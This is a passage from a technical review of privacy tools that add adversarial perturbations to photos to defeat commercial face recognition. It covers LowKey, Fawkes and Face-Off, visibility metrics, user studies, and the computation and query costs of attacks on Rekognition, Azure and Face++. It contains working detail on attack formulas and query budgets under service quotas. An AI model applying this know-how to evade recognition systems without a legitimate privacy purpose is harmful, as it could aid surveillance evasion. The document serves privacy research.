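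A made-up example shows one way this could happen. A face 1,120 pixels wide must shrink tenfold to fit a 112-pixel crop, so each pixel in the crop corresponds to a 10-by-10 block in the photo. If the resizing step reads only the four pixels in the middle of each block, changing the other 96 has no effect on the crop, and the search leaves them alone. If the service then places its crop half a crop pixel to one side, it will read pixels five places away, which the search didn't change. LowKey's blurred term spreads the change over neighbouring pixels, which should reduce this loss but may not remove it.

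Cherepanova and colleagues therefore advise people to use LowKey on smaller photos. They also found two conditions that improved protection without more noise. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy on the full-size photos fell from 32.5% to 11% when the gallery had only five images per person, because each additional photo gives the service another chance to find a match. Accuracy fell to 19% when the probe images were small, like stills from a cheap security camera. People can partly control the number of gallery images by posting fewer photos of themselves.

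JPEG compression weakened LowKey's protection only slightly. In the main test, saving the altered photos as JPEGs instead of uncompressed files raised Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy from 2.4% to 3.8% and Azure's rank-1 accuracy from 0.1% to 0.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues don't give the compression level.

Other perturbations are more fragile. Parlayıcı and colleagues compressed photos to a JPEG quality of 50 out of 100 and tested them on laboratory models. The success rate of a standard attack fell from 55.9% to 35.5%, while that of their own coarser attack fell only from 93.2% to 92.9%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* that even light compression, at a quality of 90, weakened Fawkes and another pixel-noise tool, OPOM. LowKey probably resists compression partly because of its blurred term, although Cherepanova and colleagues did not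 test compression without that term.

### Is there a free lunch?

Cherepanova and colleagues end by suggesting that there may be "no free lunch", meaning that it may be impossible to fool a modern face recognition system without visible changes. Their evidence comes from variants of one attack, LowKey, which became less effective when its noise was reduced. Another method might give more protection with the same amount of noise.

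Parlayıcı and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that methods differ in this way. They tested two attacks on Rekognition and Face++, each with and without the alignment step in the search. One was a standard transfer attack limited to changes of 16 brightness steps, and the other was their own coarser attack, which made changes of up to 26 steps, mostly on the face. The table gives the share of about 100 photos that no longer matched, with Rekognition's threshold at 80. The LPIPS scores are averages over 1,000 photos, and a lower score means less visible change.

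| Attack | LPIPS | Avoided a match on Rekognition | Avoided a match on Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.318 | 8% | 13% |
| Standard, with alignment | 0.297 | 54% | 57% |
| Coarser, mostly on the face | 0.112 | 18% | 62% |
| Coarser, mostly on the face, with alignment | 0.107 | 74% | 89% |

Including alignment greatly increased protection and slightly lowered LPIPS. The other three quality measures got somewhat worse for the standard attack, but all four improved for the coarser one. The attack in the bottom row also beats the standard attack with alignment on both protection and LPIPS. Much of the noise in the weaker attacks evidently added no protection, so the same amount of visible change can give different amounts of protection.

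This narrows the conjecture but doesn't refute it. LowKey's search already included alignment, so omitting that step can't explain why LowKey lost protection at lower noise. Even the best attack in the table let Rekognition match a quarter of the photos, and nobody has shown that its changes are invisible. The table also can't be compared directly with LowKey's results, because Parlayıcı and colleagues did not search a large gallery of different people.

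No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated LowKey's experiment on a current commercial service, with one method at several strengths and a visibility score for each. Several come close:

- *Flux-Guard* (2026), which presents a method based on an image generator, gives success rates at several values of a weight in its formula, but for laboratory models. For Face++ and Aliyun it reports average similarity to a target person.
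- *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional face avatars, plots privacy against image quality for a single person on a laboratory model. It queries Face++ separately.
- Yahn and colleagues report stronger protection than earlier methods at comparable image quality, again on laboratory models.

Wang and colleagues tested current services, at one strength per method. They ran photos altered with Fawkes, OPOM and the make-up method AMT-GAN through Rekognition and Face++, at thresholds of 80 and 74, and most still matched. They conclude that updates to the services have eroded the protection that the original papers reported. That may be right, but they used Fawkes at its middle setting and compared each altered photo with its original, which is a different test from the one in the original Fawkes paper. They also tried four other methods on Face++ using images cropped from other sources,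 and all of them matched too. This result is weak evidence, because cropping and re-saving an image can itself weaken a perturbation.

Wang and colleagues also object to the usual way of posing the problem, which limits the visible change and then maximizes protection within that limit. Some photos will then receive too little noise to prevent a match. They would instead require that the face no longer match, and keep the photo as close to the original as that allows. On a hidden service, however, an attacker can't tell whether a photo meets that requirement without submitting it.

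## How visibility is measured and what people accept

Most researchers report visible change as a score that a program calculates from the original and altered photos. These scores are easy to compute, and a method can include them in the formula it uses to search for a perturbation, as LowKey does with LPIPS and Fawkes does with DSSIM. Few researchers have asked people instead, and people's answers don't always agree with the scores.

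### What the scores calculate

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (L∞ norm) | Subtract one photo from the other and take the biggest difference in any pixel value | How many values changed, and where |
| L2 norm | Square all the differences, add them up and take the square root | Whether the change is spread thinly or concentrated in one mark |
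| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels | 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared difference); higher means more alike | The same things as the L2 norm |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Compare brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, then average over the photo; 1 means identical | A small, conspicuous mark in an otherwise unchanged photo |
| DSSIM | (1 − SSIM) ÷ 2; 0 means identical | The same things as SSIM |
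| LPIPS | Run both photos through an image-recognition network and add up the weighted squared differences between its internal responses; 0 means identical | Changes that people see but the network barely responds to |

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) points out that PSNR is basically the L2 norm of the perturbation. For photos of a given size and peak brightness, PSNR depends only on that norm, so it isn't an independent measure.

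SSIM needs a fuller formula. For one patch of an ordinary image file, with brightness from 0 to 255, it is

SSIM = (2mm′ + 6.5)(2c + 58.5) ÷ [(m² + m′² + 6.5)(v + v′ + 58.5)]

Here m and m′ are the patch's average brightness before and after the change, and v and v′ are the variances, which measure how much brightness varies within the patch. The covariance, c, is high when the two versions vary in the same pattern. The constants keep the ratio stable in very dark or very flat patches.

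An example shows why this matters for faces. The perturbation bound of 0.03 mentioned earlier equals 7.65 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, although image files store whole levels, so the largest change that fits is 7. Suppose a face image has one patch of smooth cheek, where brightness has a standard deviation of 2 levels, and one of hair, where the standard deviation is 40. In each patch, a perturbation raises half the pixels by 7.65 levels and lowers the other half by the same amount, in a pattern unrelated to the picture.

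| Measure | Cheek | Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 7.65 levels | 7.65 levels |
| PSNR | 30.5 dB | 30.5 dB |
| SSIM | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| DSSIM | 0.23 | 0.009 |

The noise is almost four times as strong as the skin's own variation on the cheek, but only a fifth as strong as the hair's own variation, so it is much easier to see on the cheek. The first two measures don't reflect this difference, so a pixel bound alone doesn't keep an attack from adding noise to the cheek.

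Pixel norms fail in other ways too. Shifting or rotating a photo slightly produces a large norm, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small.

SSIM does better on the cheek and the hair, but it didn't fit people's perception in a behavioural study reported in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Neither did any pixel norm or the internal responses of a neural network. The 3-norm came closest. It is the cube root of the summed cubes of the absolute differences, and it gives large changes more weight than the L2 norm does. Few researchers in this field use it. The paper also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms of some kind.

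The choice between the two common norms, L∞ and L2, may matter little to viewers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of photos each, with one photo in each pair altered under an L∞ limit and the other under an L2 limit. Of the 1,000 judgements, 468 favoured the L∞ photo and 532 the L2 photo, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

A perturbation can also mislead the network that computes a learned score such as LPIPS. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, describe a tool that trains photo filters to defeat face recognition. They warn that a learned score may rely on some of the same image features as a face recognition model, so a change that disrupts the model can also disrupt the score. To keep image quality under control, they had to pair the learned score with a simple formula. The average squared pixel difference was enough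 for filters trained against one recognition model but not for those trained against two, so they used SSIM for the latter.

### Detecting, noticing and posting

Even a perfect model of human vision would solve only part of the problem, because researchers can ask people different questions about an altered photo. They can ask whether people see a difference when the photo and the original are side by side, whether they would notice anything odd without the original, or whether they would post the altered photo. Papers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

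Whether people can see a change to a portrait, whether it looks strange to them, and whether they would post the result are separate questions. If a colour portrait is converted to black and white, anyone can see the change next to the original. Someone who sees only the converted version will notice that it is black and white but probably won't find it strange, and many people would happily post it. A faint line beside the nose could have the opposite result, since a stranger might take it for a real crease while the person in the photo refuses to post it.

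The similarity scores address only the first of these questions, because they all require the original, and most people who see a posted photo don't have it. Friends and relatives know the face, though, so they may notice changes that strangers miss.

For *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)* (2024), Logas, Garg and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had applied Fawkes, LowKey, pixelation and emoji stickers to their own photos. When the changes made by Fawkes or LowKey were hard to see, participants doubted that they gave any protection. When the changes were visible, participants often disliked them and described an "uncanny valley" effect, the unease caused by a face that looks almost human. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but the interviews suggest that making the changes invisible isn't enough to make people want these tools.

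### Face-Off's user studies

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gathered the most direct evidence on posting by showing photos perturbed with their Face-Off tool to 423 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks.

In the first study, 167 people rated portraits and 163 rated photos in which the face was a small part of the scene. Each person saw 20 images, with the perturbation amplified by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. For each image, they rated how strongly they agreed that they would have no problem uploading it to social media, and that they would upload it to prevent automatic tagging of their face. They then answered four questions about privacy. The researchers classed those who agreed with all four as privacy-conscious, about three-quarters of each group.

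For the portraits, 40% of respondents had no problem uploading at least one of the perturbed images. This standard is lenient, because someone who accepted only the faintest of the twenty versions would count towards the 40%. The remaining 60% apparently accepted none. Stronger amplification led to more refusals. Privacy-conscious respondents were slightly more willing than others to upload the images, and the two groups' answers differed significantly in all five ranges of amplification.

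People were much more tolerant of the photos with small faces. Most agreed to upload them in every range except the strongest. One respondent saw no difference between the images and wondered whether the researchers were repeating the same one as a test. Privacy concern made no measurable difference in the three weakest ranges. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that the privacy-conscious group found the change unacceptable in the strongest range, which is odd because this group was the more tolerant one for portraits.

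There are two possible reasons for the greater tolerance. The perturbation covers a smaller part of the photo, so it is harder to see. A wider scene also reveals where people are and what they are doing, which gives them more reason to avoid being tagged. The study changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Another study used photos of people significant to the participants. The researchers recruited 100 workers and kept the answers of the 93 who passed attention checks. Each participant uploaded a photo, received a version perturbed at a randomly chosen strength, and answered the same questions. The introduction did not explicitly mention privacy, to avoid influencing the answers. Nearly all the privacy-conscious participants (62% of the group) agreed to upload the perturbed photo, whatever the strength. The others were more likely to refuse at higher strengths, though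 most were neutral or agreed.

This result looks much better than the one for portraits, but the researchers deleted the uploaded photos immediately and don't know what was in them. They suspect many resembled the wider scenes of the first study. If so, the improvement may come from smaller faces rather than from people's attitude to their own pictures.

People in all three groups said what they intended to do, but nobody had to post anything. Some who said yes might not follow through, because posting a blotchy portrait where colleagues will see it may be embarrassing. The participants were also an unusual sample. In the study with uploaded photos, three-quarters were men and 77% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

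The photos people found acceptable may not have been protected. In the six-celebrity test described earlier, the right person was still among the three closest matches at an amplification of 1.8 for 70–80% of photos on Azure, 80–100% on Face++ and 85–95% on Rekognition. That amplification is near the middle of the range used in the first study, although the six-celebrity test used a different surrogate, so the same amplification may not produce the same strength. Still, the rates fell substantially only at higher amplification, which the first study didn't ask people to judge.

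### Are Fawkes cloaks invisible?

Shan and colleagues call their cloaks imperceptible. They write that at the DSSIM limit of 0.007, the change is "barely detectable by the naked eye" in a full-size colour photo. They also cite a claim from earlier work that people can't see changes with a DSSIM as high as 0.2, and note that their average L2 norm of 5.44 is smaller than in some previous attacks.

Cherepanova and colleagues say they got the opposite impression from using the Fawkes code, and that a *New York Times* journalist found the images in a Fawkes demonstration visibly distorted. In their own comparison, Fawkes left moustache-like marks and LowKey left spots on the skin.

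The difference in settings explains only a little of this disagreement. Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes' strongest setting, which allowed only slightly more change than the 0.007 allowed in Janssen and Carton's test.

Averaging may explain more. Suppose a mark on the upper lip covers 2% of an image and has a DSSIM of 0.3 there, with the rest of the image unchanged. The whole image then scores 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, which is within the Fawkes limit. The L2 norm can also be the same for a faint change across the whole image and a strong change in a small area. For a colour image 224 pixels square with pixel values from 0 to 1, a norm of 5.44 corresponds to fewer than 4 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly, but about 25 levels if it is confined to 2% of the values. Both sides could therefore be describing the same images accurately if one is reporting the average score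 and the other is describing the worst mark.

The claim about a DSSIM limit of 0.2 is hard to accept as a general rule, because an image could average below 0.2 with a DSSIM of 0.3 across more than half its area.

### When people prefer a visible change

In 2026, Lagogiannis and colleagues tested both tools on a larger group, 630 people from the research platform Prolific. Each person saw an original photo beside either an unaltered copy, a version altered by Fawkes or LowKey, or a version altered by one of four filters that imitate popular Instagram styles while also misleading a recognition model. Participants rated the change on the SAIA-8, the eight-statement scale that Logas and colleagues developed after their interviews.

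LowKey's photos were the closest to the originals by similarity score, but they were among the least accepted. The most accepted option was a black-and-white filter called Moon, which changed the photos more than any other. It beat both Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds of the study.

The other three filters did well less consistently. The first round used randomly chosen photos, some of them blurred, dark or not of human faces, and two of the three filters significantly outscored both older tools, Fawkes and LowKey. In the second round, which used five clear, well-lit portraits, all three outscored Fawkes, but none was significantly better than LowKey. Fawkes scored higher than LowKey in the first round but lower in the second, so the study doesn't show which one people find less objectionable.

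In a second task, the same people picked up to three of fourteen options that they would feel comfortable using on their own photos. Moon again ranked first, and most of the filters ranked above both tools, but two filters, 1977 and Sierra, ranked below them. People still reject a change that looks deliberate if they dislike the style.

The SAIA-8 combines questions that are better kept apart. Respondents rate whether the changes are immediately noticeable, whether family or friends would ask about the photo, and whether they would be unwilling to share it publicly. Agreeing with any of these statements lowers the acceptance score. Moon's success is therefore more striking, because its change is obvious at a glance. The scale leaves out the doubts about protection that people raised in the interviews, so a high score doesn't show whether they trust the tool.

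Participants judged photos of strangers, because the older tools were too slow to run on people's own photos during a survey. The filters in the study were also the less protective versions. They defeated the one recognition model used in training, but on another model almost every filtered photo still matched its original. Stronger versions altered noses or left ghostly outlines, and the researchers kept them out of the study because they assumed people would dislike them. The popularity of Moon therefore doesn't show that people would accept a filter strong enough to fool an unfamiliar model. (A later section covers how such filters, and make-up edits, work.)

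### Differences between demographic groups

The same tool can protect some groups better than others, or leave more visible marks on some groups' photos. In *Who Wore It Best?*, Merino and King ran Fawkes at three strengths on more than 120,000 American mugshot-style photos. They used ArcFace and a commercial recognition program to compare each cloaked photo with unaltered ones.

The table gives their results at the highest strength. Protection is d-prime, the gap between the average match scores with and without the cloak, divided by the scores' typical spread. The last two columns use automatic quality measures. VIF estimates how much visual detail survives, and PieAPP predicts which of two images people would prefer. Higher numbers in both columns mean more disturbance.

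| Group | Protection, ArcFace | Protection, commercial program | Disturbance, VIF | Disturbance, PieAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American men | 3.13 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.336 |
| African American women | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.205 | 0.297 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 0.344 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.331 |

African American men received the most protection against both face recognition programs, but their photos were also the most disturbed as measured by VIF. Merino and King divided protection by disturbance and concluded that African Americans as a group got more protection for each unit of visible change. But the ranking depends on the measures, and white women came first in several comparisons that used a different measure of protection. No human viewers rated the photos. A lower match score doesn't mean that a match failed, and on the commercial program even the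 largest drop was smaller than the typical spread of the scores.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Rosenberg and colleagues in which minority groups needed larger perturbations than the majority for the same protection. That would make the changes more visible on the people who may need them most. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tentatively observed that some perturbations for members of minorities failed to transfer even at high amplification, which fits Rosenberg and colleagues' finding better than Merino and King's result.

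Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tested seven ways of hiding faces, including Fawkes, blurring-type methods and generated replacement faces. The differences between groups depended more on the hiding method and the recognition model than on the photo collection, and the study did not find that cloaks consistently work best for the groups that recognition models already recognise worst. Some methods also produced no altered photo for a significant number of people, especially Asian women and Black men, because the software failed to find the face, and studies that count only finished photos leave these failures out.

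None of this directly shows whether noise is easier to see on darker or lighter skin. Merino and King leave skin tone to future work, and no published study appears to have asked people to compare noise on the two.

The same overall change in brightness raises the DSSIM score more on darker skin. If a perturbation brightens a whole patch of skin by 7.65 levels without changing its pattern, the SSIM formula gives a DSSIM of about 0.0075 for a patch with an average brightness of 40 and about 0.0004 for one with an average of 200. A fixed DSSIM limit therefore allows less overall brightening or darkening on the darker patch. This could give people with darker skin cleaner photos but weaker protection, although fine noise that leaves the average brightness unchanged wouldn't have this effect.

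## Where the time goes: repeated optimisation and repeated queries

Fawkes and LowKey are slow because they compute a new perturbation for every photo, refining it in many small steps. An attacker who uses the commercial service instead of a surrogate model must send it many queries, and the service limits how fast the attacker can send them.

### The PGD loop

PGD repeats four actions:

1. Run the altered photo through the surrogate to get its embedding (the forward pass).
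2. Work backwards through the network to find out how a small change to each pixel value would affect the embedding's distance from the original (the backward pass).
3. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases this distance.
4. Cut back any change that now exceeds the perturbation bound.

A common version of one step is

δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇ d(F(x + δ), F(x))), −ε, ε )

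Here ∇ is the gradient, which the backward pass computes. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down, for each pixel value. The step size is η, and clip keeps every change between −ε and ε.

The two passes take nearly all the time. A large network performs billions of multiplications per pass, while the last two actions need only a few operations per pixel value.

The gradient is accurate only for small changes, so the attack needs a loop. After each step, the best direction has changed for some pixel values, and finding the new one takes another pair of passes. A second graphics card can work on another photo, but it can't start the later steps of the first photo early, because each step depends on the one before.

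### The Carlini–Wagner loop within a loop

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · G(x + δ)

The first term is the squared norm of the perturbation. G measures how far the altered photo still is from meeting the goal. If the gallery contains only two people and the goal is to pass for the other one,

G = max(0, d(altered photo, other person) − d(altered photo, true person) + κ)

G falls to zero once the altered photo is closer to the other person than to the true one by a margin of κ.

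The weight c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the noise stays faint but the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with more noise than it needs. The right value differs from photo to photo, so the attack runs a full set of steps with one value, raises c after a failure or lowers it after a success, and runs the steps again.

Suppose c = 1 fails and c = 10 succeeds. The next round tries the midpoint, 5.5. If that succeeds too, the following round tries 3.25. Each round halves the range that could contain the smallest workable value, and each new success usually gives a fainter perturbation. Stopping at the first success saves time but usually leaves a noisier photo.

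The computing time for either attack is roughly

steps × search rounds × surrogate models × versions of the photo × time for one pair of passes

The "versions" term accounts for methods such as LowKey, which processes a sharp and a blurred copy of the photo at every step. The table applies the formula to LowKey and to the Face-Off attacks of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

| Attack | Steps | Search rounds | Surrogates | Versions | Pairs of passes |
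|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Off, PGD | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Face-Off, Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 100 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 800 |
| Face-Off, Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 100 | up to 10 | 1 | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| Face-Off, longer Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 800 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 12,000 |
| LowKey | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 400 |

### Why better transfer takes longer

Most methods that help a perturbation transfer increase one of these factors. Using four surrogates instead of one quadruples LowKey's computation, and adding the blurred copies doubles that. The varied crops that Croft and colleagues used multiply the computation by nine.

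Running 800 steps improved Face-Off's transfer but took eight times as long per search round as running 100. Longer searches don't always help, so other attacks may waste some of that extra time.

A larger margin, κ, adds no factor to the formula but makes the goal harder to reach, so the search needs more steps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise keeping the margin small for this reason, though they give no timings for different margins.

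Choosing a surrogate and a target can also take time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew no reliable way to predict which surrogate would transfer best or which target person to use, so they tried all the candidates. With the five models they describe and nine possible targets, that would require 45 attacks on each photo.

### Measured run times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues timed their attacks on a server with three graphics cards (two Titan XPs and a Quadro P6000). The surrogates were CenterNet, a face recognition network that took 112 by 96 pixel crops, and a version of FaceNet that took 160 by 160 pixel crops. Every attack used 100 steps per search round.

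| Attack | Photos per batch | Time with CenterNet | Time with FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5 | 6.40 s | 70.51 s |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 5 | 31.25 s | 127.81 s |
| Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 1 | 126.00 s | 373.16 s |

The slowest combination took 58 times as long as the fastest. The gap may be wider, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't state whether the times in the first two rows are for one photo or a batch of five. If they are for a batch, the fastest combination took 1.28 seconds per photo.

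The formula predicts that the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack should take eight times as long as PGD, but it took 4.9 times as long with CenterNet and 1.8 times as long with FaceNet. One possible reason is that every run spends a fixed amount of time on tasks such as preparing the network. If a pair of passes took equally long in both attacks, the measurements would imply a fixed time of about 3 seconds for CenterNet and 62 seconds for FaceNet, plus 0.036 and 0.082 seconds for each pair of passes. The time per pair would then differ by a factor of 2.3, which is close to the ratio between the numbers of pixels in the two crops. The Carlini–Wagner search may also have ended some rounds early. In either case, the formula is better at showing what makes an attack slower than at predicting its running time.

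Some of Face-Off's published results took longer to produce than these timings indicate. For the test on six celebrities described earlier, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the longer Carlini–Wagner attack with FaceNet. Scaling up the measured times gives an estimate of 17 to 32 minutes per run, depending on how much of the original time was fixed overhead.

Cherepanova and colleagues timed LowKey and Fawkes on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, processing one photo at a time. LowKey took an average of 32 seconds per photo and Fawkes took 54, across all the full-size gallery images of five randomly chosen people.

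Dividing LowKey's 32 seconds by its 400 pairs of passes gives 0.08 seconds per pair, but this is an upper limit because LowKey also calculates the LPIPS score for the whole photo at every step. A larger photo slows LPIPS but not the recognition models, because the face crops are always 112 by 112 pixels. The comparison with Fawkes is between two complete programs, and Cherepanova and colleagues ran Fawkes at its strongest setting. A weaker setting might have been faster.

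At 32 seconds each, an album of 500 photos would take LowKey about 4.4 hours. Fawkes would need 7.5 hours. Face-Off's slowest combination would need more than two days, and its fastest about 53 minutes, or 11 minutes if the published time is for a batch of five. Someone protecting an old album could leave the computer running overnight. The wait is more of a nuisance for a person who wants to post a photo now, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that it could hold up uploads. They suggest computing the perturbations in advance. (Another answer is to train a network that outputs a perturbation in one pass, which the next section covers.)

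People without a suitable graphics card can use LowKey's website. According to the site, each image typically takes about 30 seconds, but waits can be longer when many people are using it.

### Exchanging time for visible noise

Amplification happens after the search. For a colour crop of 160 by 160 pixels, it takes 76,800 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work in one pass through a network. An attacker can therefore run a shorter search and compensate by amplifying the result. To save time, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using a low margin and a higher α.

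In their test on six celebrities, amplification improved protection more than a larger margin did. The table gives the share of photos whose three closest matches still included the right person, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Service | Margin (κ) | α = 1.8 | α = 3.4 | α = 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 0 | 78% | 34% | 12% |
| Azure Face | 10 | 76% | 30% | 6% |
| Face++ | 0 | 96% | 78% | 40% |
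| Face++ | 10 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 10 | 95% | 65% | 35% |

Raising the margin from 0 to 10 lowered these rates by at most 10 percentage points. Raising α from 1.8 to 3.4 lowered them by 18 to 46 points and took almost no time.

Raising the amplification from 1.8 to 3.4 makes the photo look worse because every pixel change becomes 1.9 times as large, and 3.4 is well above the strongest amplification in the first Face-Off user study. A larger margin probably adds some noise too, but the published results don't separate its effect on noise from its effect on time.

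Amplification also wastes noise, because it strengthens the pixel changes that work on the hidden model and those that work against the attacker by the same factor. Extra computing time can instead go into finding changes that affect several surrogates, and these changes are more effective for the same amount of noise. With amplification, however, a single search can supply a range of strengths, so a person can choose among several versions of the photo without waiting again.

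Cutting LowKey's number of rounds, by contrast, reduces both time and noise. If the time is proportional to the number of rounds, 10 rounds would take about 6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for 50 rounds. But in the earlier test on full-size photos, 10 rounds gave far less protection than 50.

### Searching by query

An attacker who queries the service doesn't need a surrogate or a perturbation that transfers. But each query returns only a similarity score, or just a yes or no, whereas one backward pass through a surrogate gives the best direction for all 37,632 values in a 112-by-112 colour crop. Testing each value separately would take 37,632 queries for a single step.

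Query attacks therefore test changes to many pixels at once and keep the ones that help. For example, in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues built up a grey pattern from soft-edged blobs, to be printed and worn on the forehead. In each round they tried several random blobs and kept the one that lowered the similarity score most. The search used 10,000 to 20,000 queries to a copy of ArcFace, which they treated as a black box.

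The finished patch prevented a match for 80.7% of the photo pairs in one standard collection. Much of that success came within the first few thousand queries, and later queries added less. The search regularly restarted from a blank patch while keeping a record of the best patch so far. Without these seemingly wasteful restarts, success fell to 58.0%, because the search could get stuck on a pattern that no single extra blob improved.

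Other budgets range from the 1,000 or more queries mentioned earlier to 10,000. *RAF* (Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022) gives the higher figure for an attack that aims for the smallest possible perturbation.

The result of stopping early depends on where the search starts. Kaznacheev and colleagues began with no pattern and lowered the score step by step, so stopping too soon would leave a face that still matches. Other searches begin with an image so heavily changed that the match already fails, then move it back towards the original in small steps, using a query to check each one. The attacker keeps the cleaner image if the match still fails, and otherwise returns to the previous image and tries another direction. The attacker therefore has a working image from the beginning and uses the queries to make it look better.

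In an invented example, the first image differs from the original by an average of 100 brightness steps per pixel value. Half of the queries succeed, and each success reduces the remaining difference by 0.4%. The third column is based on 20 queries a minute, the limit for free accounts in Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits*, and the last column is based on the paid limit of 10 a second.

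| Queries | Average change remaining | Time on a free account | Time on a paid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | – | – |
| 500 | 37 steps | 25 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 | 13 steps | 50 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,500 | 5 steps | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

Stopping after 500 queries instead of 1,500 saves 50 minutes on the free account but leaves more than seven times as much change to the image. A real search would slow down as it approached the smallest change that still works, so the last improvements would take more queries than they do here.

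Kasichainula and colleagues describe the same trade-off for attacks that bend the shape of a face, which either produce poor images or need a huge number of queries. Their own method tries a short list of ready-made distortions, such as raising the eyebrows or stretching the nose, and needed fewer than seven queries to mislead Rekognition. It needs so few because it doesn't search for the smallest change that works. In their examples, Rekognition still recognised the celebrity with the mildest raised eyebrows and the mildest smile, but not with slightly stronger versions.

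### Quotas and prices

The delay in a query attack comes mostly from the provider's limits. The next table gives the shortest possible time for 10,000 queries under the default limits in 2026.

| Service | Limit | Shortest time for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free | 20 a minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Azure Face, paid | 10 a second | 17 minutes |
| Rekognition, comparing two faces | 100 a second | 1 minute 40 seconds |
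| Rekognition, searching a gallery | 50 a second | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Face++, free | 500 a month | 20 months |

The Rekognition figures come from *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, a list on the training website AWS Fundamentals, and apply only in some regions. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* gives default limits of 100 or 50 requests a second for the main image operations in three regions, including Northern Virginia and Ireland, and 25 or 5 in the others. At 5 requests a second, 10,000 queries take 33 minutes.

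Azure can take twice as long as the table shows. It needs one call to detect the face in a new photo and another to compare it, and nearly every call counts as one transaction, according to Microsoft's *Face API pricing*. So 10,000 attempts use 20,000 transactions, which take almost 17 hours on a free account and 33 minutes on a paid one. Paying customers can ask for a higher limit, but they have to describe what they use the service for, and Microsoft decides case by case.

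A high rate limit also doesn't help much if each query depends on the previous answer. If every answer takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, 10,000 queries in sequence take about 33 minutes, even on a service that allows 100 a second. The forehead-patch search avoids part of this delay because the attacker can send all the candidates in a round at once.

Face++ has changed its usage limits the most. An earlier version of its *Free Policy* set no limit on total use and let free accounts share a capacity of three queries a second. In January 2026 Face++ announced a monthly cap, and free users now get 500 comparisons and 500 gallery searches before the service returns an error. It also restricts internet addresses that register several accounts to get around the cap. Even an attack that needs only 1,000 comparisons would now take two months on a free account.

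Kaznacheev and colleagues argue that their method is efficient enough to be practical under commercial limits. The arithmetic supports this claim for paid accounts on Azure and Rekognition, but they tested the method only on models they ran themselves.

Money is a smaller obstacle for a single photo. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 per image for the first million images a month, so 10,000 queries cost $10. Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed the same price in their 2020 tests. New customers can get up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 queries at that price.

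Protecting a whole album this way would be too expensive for most people. At 10,000 queries per photo, 500 photos need 5 million queries, which would cost $4,200 in one month with the discount AWS gives after the first million. The queries would take at least 14 hours at 100 a second and nearly six days at 10 a second. LowKey could process the same album in 4.4 hours on a home computer, with no charge per photo.

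### What the queries reveal

Starting a query search from a heavily distorted image doesn't remove the privacy risk described earlier. To learn whether an altered photo still matches, the attacker must give the service something to compare it with, usually an unaltered photo of the same person. The provider also receives thousands of altered versions, which look more and more like the original as the search goes on.

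This matters less to a person whose photos the provider already holds, or who uses a public reference photo. It also matters less to someone who trusts the provider they query and wants to avoid a different company's system, but then the perturbation has to transfer to that system, which again requires extra noise.

Querying a model on one's own computer reveals nothing to the service and has no quota. At the 9 to 15 milliseconds per face that Deng and colleagues measured for ArcFace, 10,000 queries would take about two minutes. Kaznacheev and colleagues worked this way, and their patch also prevented a match for 86.4% of pairs on FaceNet, which they had not queried during the search. However, anyone with their own copy of a model can usually run backward passes on it, so they will rarely need 10,000 queries to find a direction that one backward pass would give.

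Surrogate-based tools can raise the same privacy problem if they run on someone else's computer. LowKey's website stores uploaded images until it has processed them, then deletes them, so users have to trust its operators with the unaltered photos.

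## Computing the change in a single pass

Fawkes and LowKey run a new search for every photo. The alternative is to search once, in advance, and save a result that people can apply almost instantly. The result can be a neural network that outputs a perturbation for any face, one pattern for everyone, or a separate pattern for each person that works on all of their photos.

### How ReFace trains a generator

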